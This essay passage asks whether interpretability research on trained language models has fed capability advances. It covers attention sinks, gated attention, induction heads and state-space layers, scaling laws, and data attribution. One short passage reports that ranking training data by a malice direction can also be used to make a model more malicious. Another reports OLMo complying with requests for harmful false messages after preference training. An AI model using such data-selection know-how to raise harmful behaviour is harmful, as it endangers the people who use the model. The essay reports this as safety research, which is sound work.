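Xiao and colleagues also recommended adding a learned sink token to the start of every training text. They compared three small models, each with 160 million parameters. One used ordinary softmax, one had an extra 1 in the softmax denominator (an idea Evan Miller had published the same year in a blog post, *Attention is off by one*), and one was trained with the sink token. When the sink-token model could attend only to that token and recent text, it had a perplexity of 18.01. The ordinary model needed at least two of its first tokens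 to reach 18.05, and the model with the extra 1 needed four to reach 18.01.

An extra 1 does not help much by itself. In the example above, the four irrelevant tokens would still have a total weight of 4/5. To get this down to 0.17, the head would have to lower all four scores from 0 to −3, because

4e⁻³ / (1 + 4e⁻³) = 4 / (e³ + 4).

A learned sink token makes this work by the head unnecessary. But the small model trained with one scored about the same as the ordinary model on a set of standard tests. The ablation shows that the token makes long conversations more convenient, though it gives no reason to expect better answers in short ones.

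In August 2025 a related design appeared in two models whose weights OpenAI released. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, so that it can "pay no attention to any tokens". If b is that number, written as an exponent, the formula is

a_j = e^(x_j) / (e^b + Σ_k e^(x_k)).

This is the extra term from the example, where b was 3. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds 2,304 numbers to a model of about 117 billion parameters. The card cites Miller as well as Xiao and colleagues. These citations are unusually direct evidence that an analysis of finished models influenced the design of a large new one in less than two years.

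The evidence that the change improved the model is much weaker. OpenAI describes the term in one sentence and does not compare models with and without it. Xiao and colleagues had not tested this exact form either. They tried a fixed 1 and a learned token, but not a learned number in the denominator. The rest of the design suggests a likely reason for including the term. In alternate layers of the gpt-oss models, a head can attend only to a band of 128 tokens, so the first token of a long text soon falls outside the band and cannot serve as a sink. A term built into the softmax is always available. If so, the term addresses the same problem that Xiao and colleagues had solved, but OpenAI does not say so.

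Engineers might have solved the problem without studying attention maps. A jump in perplexity from about 5 to over 5,000 is hard to miss, and it happens just when the first tokens leave the store, so putting them back is a natural thing to try. Miller's change to softmax also seems to have come from analysis, though it is even simpler and could have come from someone who disliked the formula. Xiao and colleagues say that his proposal followed similar observations about outliers, the unusually large activations that make it hard to store a network's numbers with less precision. Two lines of work on trained models thus led to the idea that a head needs a way to do nothing.

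### Gated attention, and finding a design by testing thirty

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba arrived at a different remedy. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax alone and multiplied the head's output y by a gate,

y′ = y ⊙ σ(xW),

where x holds the activations of the current token, W is a learned matrix, σ keeps each result between 0 and 1, as in a probe, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever the weights add up to. In the example with four irrelevant tokens, a gate of 0.17 has the same effect on the output as the extra e³. The difference is that a sink term gives way automatically when a token with a high score turns up, while a gate has to judge from the current token alone whether the head will be useful.

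In a model with 15 billion parameters, gating the output of each attention head reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Accuracy rose from 58.8 to 60.8 per cent on the MMLU exam questions and from 52.9 to 55.3 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems. The gates added 201 million parameters, which might have helped by themselves, so Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that used the same number for extra attention heads instead. Its perplexity fell only to 5.953. A much smaller gate, with one number per head and 1.6 million parameters in all, reduced perplexity to 5.792. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the gating rather than the added parameters.

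Gates also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, one smaller model failed to train without gates, but with them it trained normally and beat the best result achieved without gates. Advances like this concern people who worry about capabilities because they make larger models easier to train.

Gating also nearly eliminated the attention sink. On average, heads in the ordinary model gave 46.7 per cent of their attention to the first token, and gates cut this to 4.8 per cent. In one layer the figure fell from 83 to 4 per cent. The gated models also performed better on texts longer than those they had trained on, scoring more than 10 points higher on one test.

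By their account, Qiu and colleagues arrived at a better architecture by studying what gates contribute to neural networks, not by studying attention sinks. Designers have used gates for decades. The team had noticed that an existing design, which used a gate to choose among several versions of a head, kept most of its advantage with only one version to choose from, which suggested that the gate itself was helping. They then compared more than 30 variants, with gates in five different positions, and they present the disappearance of the sink as something they found along the way.

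Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to two effects of the gate, and connect only the second with attention sinks. First, a head applies two matrices in a row to the information it collects, which is equivalent to applying a single, rather restricted matrix. A gate between the two allows the head to compute more, which would help even if attention sinks did no harm. Second, most gate values are close to 0, which lets a head discard what it does not need for a particular token. Their comparisons show convincingly that gates work, but they give much less evidence about what each effect contributes.

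Researchers found gated attention by trial and error, using enough computing power to train dozens of large models. Analysis contributed an explanation, which may help the next designer choose among variants. By its designers' account, gated attention is mostly not an example of the improvements that Potts credits to research on attention, although it looks like one at first.

This evidence supports the proposed line fairly well for language models. Experiments on training produced the large, measured gain in capability, while analysis of finished models produced a way to keep long conversations stable and a term in gpt-oss whose benefit OpenAI did not report. The evidence supports the line less well for image models, where Zeiler and Fergus found a better design by looking inside a network, and Jiang and colleagues used the same approach to improve a model without further training.

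OpenAI presumably had a reason to add the term, and its tests may have found a benefit that it did not publish. Outsiders know about the term only because OpenAI released the weights. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their attention formulas, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the models released in 2026 use a sink term, a gate or neither.

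## Whether the study of induction heads led to better language models

Research on induction heads is a better case than gated attention for testing whether explaining networks helps people build them, because the designers of several new architectures have written that they drew on it. Safety researchers at Anthropic published the main study in March 2022. By that December, a group based mainly at Stanford had used it to design a new kind of layer, and designers still use tests derived from that group's in 2026.

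### How an induction head completes a pattern

Given the four tokens "red fox saw red", a model that relies on the pattern will predict "fox" next, because "fox" followed the earlier "red". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of attention heads that makes this prediction in two steps.

A head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token. The activations for "fox" then record that the previous token was "red", and the activations for "saw" record that it was "fox". In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with these records. The current token is the second "red", and the only position with a record of "red" is "fox". The head therefore gives most of its attention weight to "fox" and makes "fox" more likely as the next token.

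The induction head depends on the records that the earlier head wrote, so an ordinary transformer must have at least two layers to contain one. The two heads work equally well on nonsense and do not store any facts about foxes. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random sequences.

### A bump in the training curve

Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads produce most of a model's in-context learning. They measured this by how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference stayed below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and then hardly changed. A difference of 0.4 in the loss (−log p) means that the model typically gives the right token e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as much probability at the 500th position as at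 the 50th.

Induction heads formed during the same short period, which also shows up as a bump in the training loss. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, models became better after the bump at predicting the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys" when the phrase had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, which would lead an induction head to predict "Dursley" again.

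Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. An attention head normally scores token j by comparing the current token with a list of numbers k_j, called a key, computed from token j. In their "smeared key" models, each key also includes some of the previous one:

k_j ← σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1}

The parameter α, which controls how much of the previous token's key is mixed into each token's key, is learned during training. This mixing lets a single head find a token by what came before it, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with these smeared keys developed in-context learning, and deeper models with them developed it sooner than usual. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from small trained models. In attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

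The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each. They also admit that something more general, such as the ability to combine the work of different layers, might develop at the same time and produce both effects.

This study was already on the riskier side of the proposed line. The researchers were working on safety and used the experimental models only for study, but they followed 34 transformers through training and changed how some of them learned. An earlier Anthropic paper had explained how induction heads work by analysing small trained models. The training experiments then suggested that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, and this later claim attracted model designers.

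### Why designers wanted to replace attention

Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons as a text of 1,000.

A state space model instead keeps a running summary x of fixed size. For each new input u_i it computes

x_i = Ax_{i−1} + Bu_i
y_i = Cx_i + Du_i,

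where y_i is the output and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. To produce the next token, the model needs only the latest summary. During training, a standard algorithm can process a whole text of N tokens in time proportional to N log N. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 then costs about 167 times as much, not 10,000. But in 2022 these models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

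*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two artificial tasks to find out why. In the "induction head" task, a special symbol appears among some letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then one of the letters again, and has to give the number paired with it, which for "a" is 2. Fu and colleagues chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that such abilities account for most in-context learning.

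"Hungry Hungry Hippos" uses the tasks to test two existing state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, and a new one called H3. It also reports on models with about 125 million parameters trained on ordinary web text.

| Layer | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
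| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

From the failures, Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers could not reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens far apart. They designed H3 to do both. Its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V are three learned versions of the input and each SSM is a state space model. The inner one delays K by a token, so that when "2" arrives the layer can check whether "a" came just before. If it did, the multiplication by V passes "2" to the outer SSM, which stores it. When "a" appears again, Q lets the stored "2" out. The delay does the same job as the early head in an induction pair, or as a smeared key.

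### How much of H3's success came from the tests

H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer's perplexity, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by a point. Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a big collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

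The last column of the table suggests that the study of induction heads contributed little to this. On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points of perplexity. Once both had two attention layers, the difference was only 0.2, although Gated State Spaces had done barely better than guessing on the induction task (6.8 per cent, against 5 for random answers). Other researchers had already combined Gated State Spaces with attention. The tests were also a poor guide to which of the two older layers was better, since S4D scored higher than Gated State Spaces on both tasks but had worse perplexity.

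Without attention, H3 had weaknesses that were not apparent from its perplexity. A pure H3 model with 125 million parameters averaged 40.4 per cent on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the hybrid of H3 and attention averaged 53.9 per cent at the same size.

The tasks were still useful to designers, mainly because they took little compute. Each used a tiny two-layer network and 5,000 examples of at most about 30 tokens, repeated 200 times, or roughly 30 million tokens. The comparison on web text used 50 billion tokens for each model, and the models were thousands of times larger. A designer could therefore reject many bad layers before training one full-sized model. Hobbhahn and Chan had this kind of benefit in mind when they warned that interpretability might speed up ordinary development, although here designers used a test that came from the analysis and didn't have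 to look inside the new layers.

### Hyena and a test that was too easy

A few months later Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, extended H3 into an architecture with no attention. They write that they relied on tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and made the tasks harder by adding symbols and lengthening the sequences. Hyena alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier tokens. At 335 million parameters it matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 per cent less computation. Its layers ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000.

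In 2023, Dan Hendrycks asked for an example of an advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and someone offered Hyena. By the end of that year, Hyena looked less impressive. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data, with a strong transformer as the baseline. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3 (lower is better).

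Arora and colleagues then looked at which tokens caused the difference. They picked out tokens that a model could predict by recalling a phrase from earlier in the text, excluding phrases so common that the model might have memorised them in training. These were 6.4 per cent of the tokens, but on average they accounted for 82 per cent of the gap between the new architectures and attention. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

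Yet H3 and Hyena had done well on recall tasks. Arora and colleagues found that these tasks usually asked a single question, always in the same place, about fewer than 50 different symbols. Ordinary text requires many recalls at unpredictable points, with a vocabulary of thousands. Their replacement, *multi-query associative recall*, might show a model

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and then ask about A, C, F, E and B in turn, so that the right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The experiments used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens with only 64 numbers per token. The convolution-based models needed about as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the text. The weights in such a convolution depend on how far back a token is and not on what it is, so the model has difficulty finding a name that may be 10 or 200 tokens away.

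The repair experiments are the best evidence that recall was the problem. Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a simple convolutional model with a perplexity of 11.01. With full attention, its perplexity fell to 8.59, better than the transformer's. Applying the new layers only to tokens that had already occurred in the text lowered it to 9.54, while applying them to randomly chosen tokens raised it to 12.94. In a smaller model, applying them to random tokens helped a little, but much less than applying them to repeated tokens.

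*Zoology* credits research on induction heads with persuading designers to take recall seriously, but it also cites work on associative recall going back to 1969. Fu and colleagues took their recall task from a 2016 paper. Arora and colleagues found the flaw in Hyena by sorting its mistakes, which doesn't require knowing what happens inside the network.

### Memories that a model can correct

A convolution applies the same rule to every token. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a state space layer whose updates depend on the current token, so it can keep some tokens and ignore others. This raised accuracy from 56.4 to 99.8 per cent on a task that requires copying selected tokens. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba also solved an induction task perfectly on sequences of up to 1,048,576. But the induction task had 16 symbols, which made it much like the easy tests that Arora and colleagues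 criticised in the same month.

Another group of designs, called linear attention, stores information in a matrix S. To store a value v under a key k, the layer adds vkᵀ to S, and to look up a key q it computes Sq. Suppose k has length one and the layer stores 4 under it and later 7. Looking up k then gives 11, because the new value has been added to the old one. The *delta rule* fixes this:

S_t = S_{t−1}(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

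When β is 1, the first term deletes whatever S held under k before the second writes the new value, so the answer is 7. When β is 0.5, the layer replaces only half of the old value and returns 5.5. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, also multiply the old memory by a number α between 0 and 1, which allows the layer to clear everything quickly when the subject changes:

S_t = αS_{t−1}(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

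They start from the observation that linear transformers had been poor at retrieval. A few months earlier, *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) had tested the ungated delta rule on multi-query recall and other artificial tasks. It reported that the rule was better at recall than the alternatives but struggled with one memorisation task.

Recall tests therefore helped designers show what the delta rule was good for, but they didn't produce the rule, which Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber had already used in a linear transformer in 2021. Even with the rule, a memory with 128 numbers per key can keep at most 128 keys entirely separate, because a space of 128 dimensions has only 128 perpendicular directions. Attention has no such limit, which is a good reason to keep some attention layers.

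### Models that use these layers now

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, combine gated delta-rule layers with attention. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among recent models that use some form of linear attention.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a layer that generalises Yang and colleagues' rule by giving each head several α values instead of one. Their model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them at a time. According to Frankenstein Transformer's *KDA Attention*, the manual for a software package that includes the layer, Kimi Linear beats full attention on every task its developers tried. It also needs up to 75 per cent less memory for earlier tokens and generates text up to six times as fast when the context is a million tokens long. A chart in the Chinese translation,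 *Kimi Linear* (2026), gives scores of 47.2 for full attention, 47.9 for a hybrid with Yang and colleagues' layer and 51.0 for Kimi Linear. These are the developers' own results.

*Complex KDA* (2026) compares models on nine tests of language ability. A transformer in which some layers see only recent tokens averaged 50.9 per cent. A hybrid with Yang and colleagues' layer averaged 52.3, and one with Kimi's layer 52.7. The best of the established hybrids averaged 54.0. Its layer, from *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) by researchers at NVIDIA, erases and writes with separate strengths instead of using β for both. The improvements in accuracy are small compared with the savings in memory and time on long texts.

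Designers of new layers still report recall tests. *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models* (2026) compares its layer with Yang and colleagues' on multi-query recall. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) uses the same task and three others less related to induction, such as repeating a sequence backwards. The task can still separate good designs from bad ones if it is long enough. In *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), two versions of a layer both recalled more than 99 per cent of 256 pairs, but with 1,024 pairs one recalled 57 per cent and the other 34 per cent.

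Researchers have also begun to explain the new architectures, which bears on James Payor's prediction that better designs will use up the understanding people have gained. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models the linear layers help determine what to retrieve, and the attention layers then retrieve it. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) studies induction in Mamba, which has no attention heads, by comparing its running summaries at matching points in a repeated sequence. It reports that Mamba needs more context than a transformer before induction emerges. Some of the earlier understanding still applies to the new architectures, although researchers had to find new ways to measure induction.

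### Chan's verdict on H3

In September 2023 a LessWrong post presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Lawrence Chan replied that the H3 paper was one reason he and Marius Hobbhahn wrote their essay on publishing, because people in AI safety had worried about it on Twitter. He did not think H3 should change anyone's opinion much. Other researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or lasted as models grew.

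His explanation was the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human insight. Chan thought it applied to almost every attempt to add structure to neural networks. A few exceptions came up in the discussion, including attention itself and the connections that carry activations past each layer. Chan also acknowledged that so few advances last that each case is weak evidence, while a single success inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

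He was right about the layers. None of the four models that *SpectralShift* lists uses H3 or Hyena. But recall tests have lasted from that period, and so has the practice of combining a few attention layers with others that need less computation. A model with 48 billion parameters now uses layers that researchers developed with the help of such tests. If the tests count as an advance inspired by interpretability, Chan's generalisation is much harder to defend in 2026 than it was when he made it.

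Whether they should count depends on how much the research on induction heads contributed. It certainly inspired people, as Fu and colleagues and Poli and colleagues both say. It also helped give designers a diagnostic test. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, says that H3 was the first to close most of the gap with attention, and that its designers had diagnosed the problem "concretely rather than generically".

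The evidence that designers needed the research is weak. Associative recall and the delta rule are both older than the study by Olsson and colleagues, and adding attention to Gated State Spaces worked almost as well as adding it to H3. Transformers need so much computation for long texts that companies would have looked for more efficient layers anyway, and they would probably have noticed before long that their models failed to recall names. The research may have saved them some months, but nobody has a way to measure how many. The case still does not meet Hendrycks's standard of decisive influence, although the evidence is now much better than a citation in the Hyena paper.

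The finding spread from people who wanted to make AI safe to people who wanted better language models in only a little over nine months. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, was wary of results that help capabilities researchers without helping anyone understand models. The study would have passed his test, because people learned a good deal from it about how transformers work.

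## Whether measurements of trained models have changed data, compute and optimisers

Besides choosing an architecture, developers decide before a training run how large the model will be, how much text and which text to train it on, and which optimiser will adjust the weights. Researchers have measured trained models to help with each of these decisions, and the route from measurement to use has often been much shorter than the route from induction heads to H3.

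### Fitting a curve to other training runs

Scaling laws are the hardest case for the proposed line. Someone who fits one doesn't have to look inside any network. She needs three numbers for each trained model: its parameters N, the tokens D it trained on and its final loss L. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, related them by the formula

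L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. The five constants come from fitting the curve to real models.

Training costs roughly

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the gradient takes about four more. With C fixed, a larger model has to make do with less text. The best division is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other gains nothing, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving this together with the cost formula gives

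N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, a developer with 100 times the compute should build a model ten times as large and train it on ten times as much text.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported a very different fit, in which, as compute C increases, model size N should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of text D as C^0.27. Under that rule, 100 times the compute calls for a model 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the field responded by building larger and larger models while keeping the amount of text about the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on 300 billion tokens.

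Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on Kaplan's group lowering the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Many of the earlier models were also very small. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later nearly reproduced the old result by copying details of the old set-up, including leaving the final layer out of the parameter count. The earlier advice therefore seems to have come from how Kaplan's group ran its experiments and counted parameters.

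### Gopher's budget, divided three ways

Gopher's training took about 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the earlier fit gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters for a budget of 10²¹ operations. Gopher's budget is 576 times larger, so the earlier exponent gives 4.68 × 576^0.73, or about 485 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for 198 billion tokens. The new fit gave 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens for the same budget. To test the new fit, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

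The formula shows why this should help. The constants used below are the later, more accurate estimates from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024): E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fit, extended to this budget | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.042 | 0.154 | 2.013 |
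| Gopher, as built | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla, as built | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Having too little text added more than twice as much to Gopher's loss as having too few parameters. The loss fell by only 0.026, but Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0. A group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

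Some of this improvement may have had other causes. Chinchilla used a different optimiser and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, and with four times as much training text it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled experiment. They trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one close to the optimal size according to the earlier fit and one close to their own estimate of 2.86 billion parameters. The model near their estimate, which was the smaller of the two, finished with the lower loss.

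Developers can use the curve directly, calculating the model size by putting their compute budget into the formula. Most explanations of networks are relatively safe because using them to improve training takes further invention, which the curve does not require.

However, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to fit the curve, rather than studying models that already existed. A defender of the line could reasonably call this research on training, which would put it on the correct side of the line.

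### A correction taken from a published chart

Besiroglu and colleagues, then at the research institute Epoch AI, worked from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and trained no language models. They extracted the position and colour of each point. The positions gave the size and compute of 245 models, and the colours gave the losses. After setting aside five outliers, they fitted the same formula again.

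The refitted constants differed from the published ones by far more than chance could explain. The published curve recommended about 70 tokens per parameter. The new curve recommended about 20, in line with Hoffmann's two other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the errors when it should have summed them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding the constants for publication had made the fit even worse.

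For Gopher's compute budget, the optimal model size is about 40 billion parameters with the original constants and about 72 billion with the corrected ones. But by the corrected formula, choosing 40 billion would raise the loss by only about 0.004, because loss changes little with model size near the optimum.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run. By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take about 30 per cent more compute, but generating each token afterwards would take about half as much.

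Besiroglu's work is post-hoc analysis, but it produced the same kind of formula as Hoffmann's, which developers can use. The proposed line would therefore put Hoffmann's original fit on the risky side and Besiroglu's more accurate one on the safe side. Classing every scaling law as training research would avoid this, but the rule would then depend on what people can do with a result rather than on whether the researcher changed a training run.

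These measurements also help with safety. If outsiders can predict how capable a model trained on a given budget will be, regulators and safety researchers have some warning of what is coming. The measurements can also expose safety tests that merely track general capability, which is the concern of *Safetywashing*. For example, better use of compute raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, from 29.5 per cent for Gopher to 43.6 per cent for Chinchilla, with neither model shown any examples first. It left another supposed measure of safety, the toxicity of the text the models wrote unprompted, almost unchanged.

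### Working out which examples taught a behaviour

A scaling law treats one token of text as much like another. Data attribution asks which training examples caused a particular behaviour, and Barez and colleagues include it in their survey of interpretability methods. The classic tool is the influence function,

I(train, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

The influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if a developer gave one training example slightly more weight and retrained the model, without doing the retraining. ∇L(train) and ∇L(test) are the gradients of the loss on the training example and the test example. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for the model's weights moving less in directions where the loss curves sharply. A negative result means that giving the training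 example more weight would lower the test loss.

A model with two weights shows why H matters. Let the training gradient be (−2, 1) and the test gradient (1, 1). Their inner product is −2 + 1 = −1, so at first sight the two examples pull the model in opposite directions. But suppose the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The influence is then

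−(−2/10 + 1/1) = −0.8,

and the example helps after all. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

Koh and Liang's work on mislabelled examples and Agia's on robot demonstrations show that developers can use such estimates to improve a model. Safety researchers use them too. *Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the single test example with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice. It also finds that comparing training examples with a probe gives similar results to the full calculation and runs more than ten times as fast.

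*Concept Influence* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, was fine-tuned on a public collection of conversations. Training on the whole collection raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 per cent, but also made harmful answers a little more common. Training on only the 5 per cent ranked "safest" produced a model that was just as able and scored substantially lower for malice. This was safety research, but the result was also a way to get the same ability from a twentieth of the data. It is less clear how much of that saving was due to the ranking, since a comparison with the full collection can't separate the benefit of choosing good examples from the possibility that the model needed fewer examples anyway.

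Anyone who has the ranking can also use it to make a model more malicious. *Concept Influence* found that when researchers kept the examples that most encouraged malice, the malice score of a model trained on insecure code rose from roughly 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### Goodfire's probe for bad training data

In April 2026 Goodfire published a similar method that needs no Hessian. Goodfire researchers Xiao and Aranguri had already applied it in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) to OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers released the training data and several intermediate versions. The last stage they studied was preference training, where each example is a prompt with two answers, and training makes the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

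Preference training had an unwanted effect on OLMo. The model still refused a plain request to write a false message about a competitor, but it often complied when the request also set a 50-word limit. The version from just before preference training would have refused even with the limit.

To find the cause, the researchers collected 150 harmful prompts on which the two versions behaved differently. They ran both answers to each prompt through the earlier version, averaged the activations over each answer and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of these differences is a direction v that stands for the change from refusing to complying. For every pair in the training data, they computed a similar difference d between the accepted and rejected answers. They then ranked the pairs by

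cos(v, d) = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖),

which is close to 1 when a training pair pushes the model in the direction of the unwanted change. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer went along with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused it.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent, but slightly worsened performance in school mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. Leaving out everything from the four worst was the crudest method and the most effective, reducing harmful answers by 84 per cent with no loss in mathematics.

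Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run over the whole dataset. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and asking a language model to judge every pair cost $500. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs, but the probe did better when they removed 30,000.

Other researchers had much less success when they tried probes, a language model as judge and variants of Goodfire's method on broad behaviours learned during ordinary fine-tuning. Their forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that removing the examples these methods picked out often worked worse than removing examples at random. Goodfire targeted a narrow behaviour that its training pairs rewarded almost explicitly. When thousands of varied examples each contribute a little to a behaviour, there may be no small group to remove.

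So far, the measured benefit of Goodfire's method is improved safety. Scores for mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same after filtering, so the experiment had almost no capabilities externality. But the method can be applied to any difference between two sets of answers. A developer could build v from right and wrong solutions to programming problems and keep the highest-ranking pairs. Trying this would require no new discovery, although the forum post is a reason to doubt that it would work well for something as broad as programming.

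In June 2026 Goodfire introduced "predictive data debugging". Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes it as a way to predict, before a full training run, which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress. With this method, the developer studies a model to decide what to teach it next. McGrath has proposed making the same kind of selection on a finer scale, by choosing what the model learns from each gradient.

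### Training text that makes induction heads form sooner

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced a component of a network back to training data, whereas most earlier work had traced a behaviour. They changed the influence function by replacing the test loss with a measure of how well an induction head works, and by counting only the head's own weights. They then scored all the text that small Pythia models were trained on while the heads were forming.

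The most influential text was extremely repetitive, including XML and LaTeX files, database entries and meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. This makes sense, because an induction head only helps when something recurs. The top tenth of the examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

Chen and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. Induction heads appeared sooner when they duplicated the influential examples and later when they removed them. Doing this with random examples made almost no difference. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads, which adds to the evidence from Olsson and colleagues that the two are connected, though Chen and colleagues admit that both might depend on something else. No particular example was essential. The heads continued to develop even when training ignored 95 per cent of the text during the critical period, and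 the altered models eventually reached about the same level as the others.

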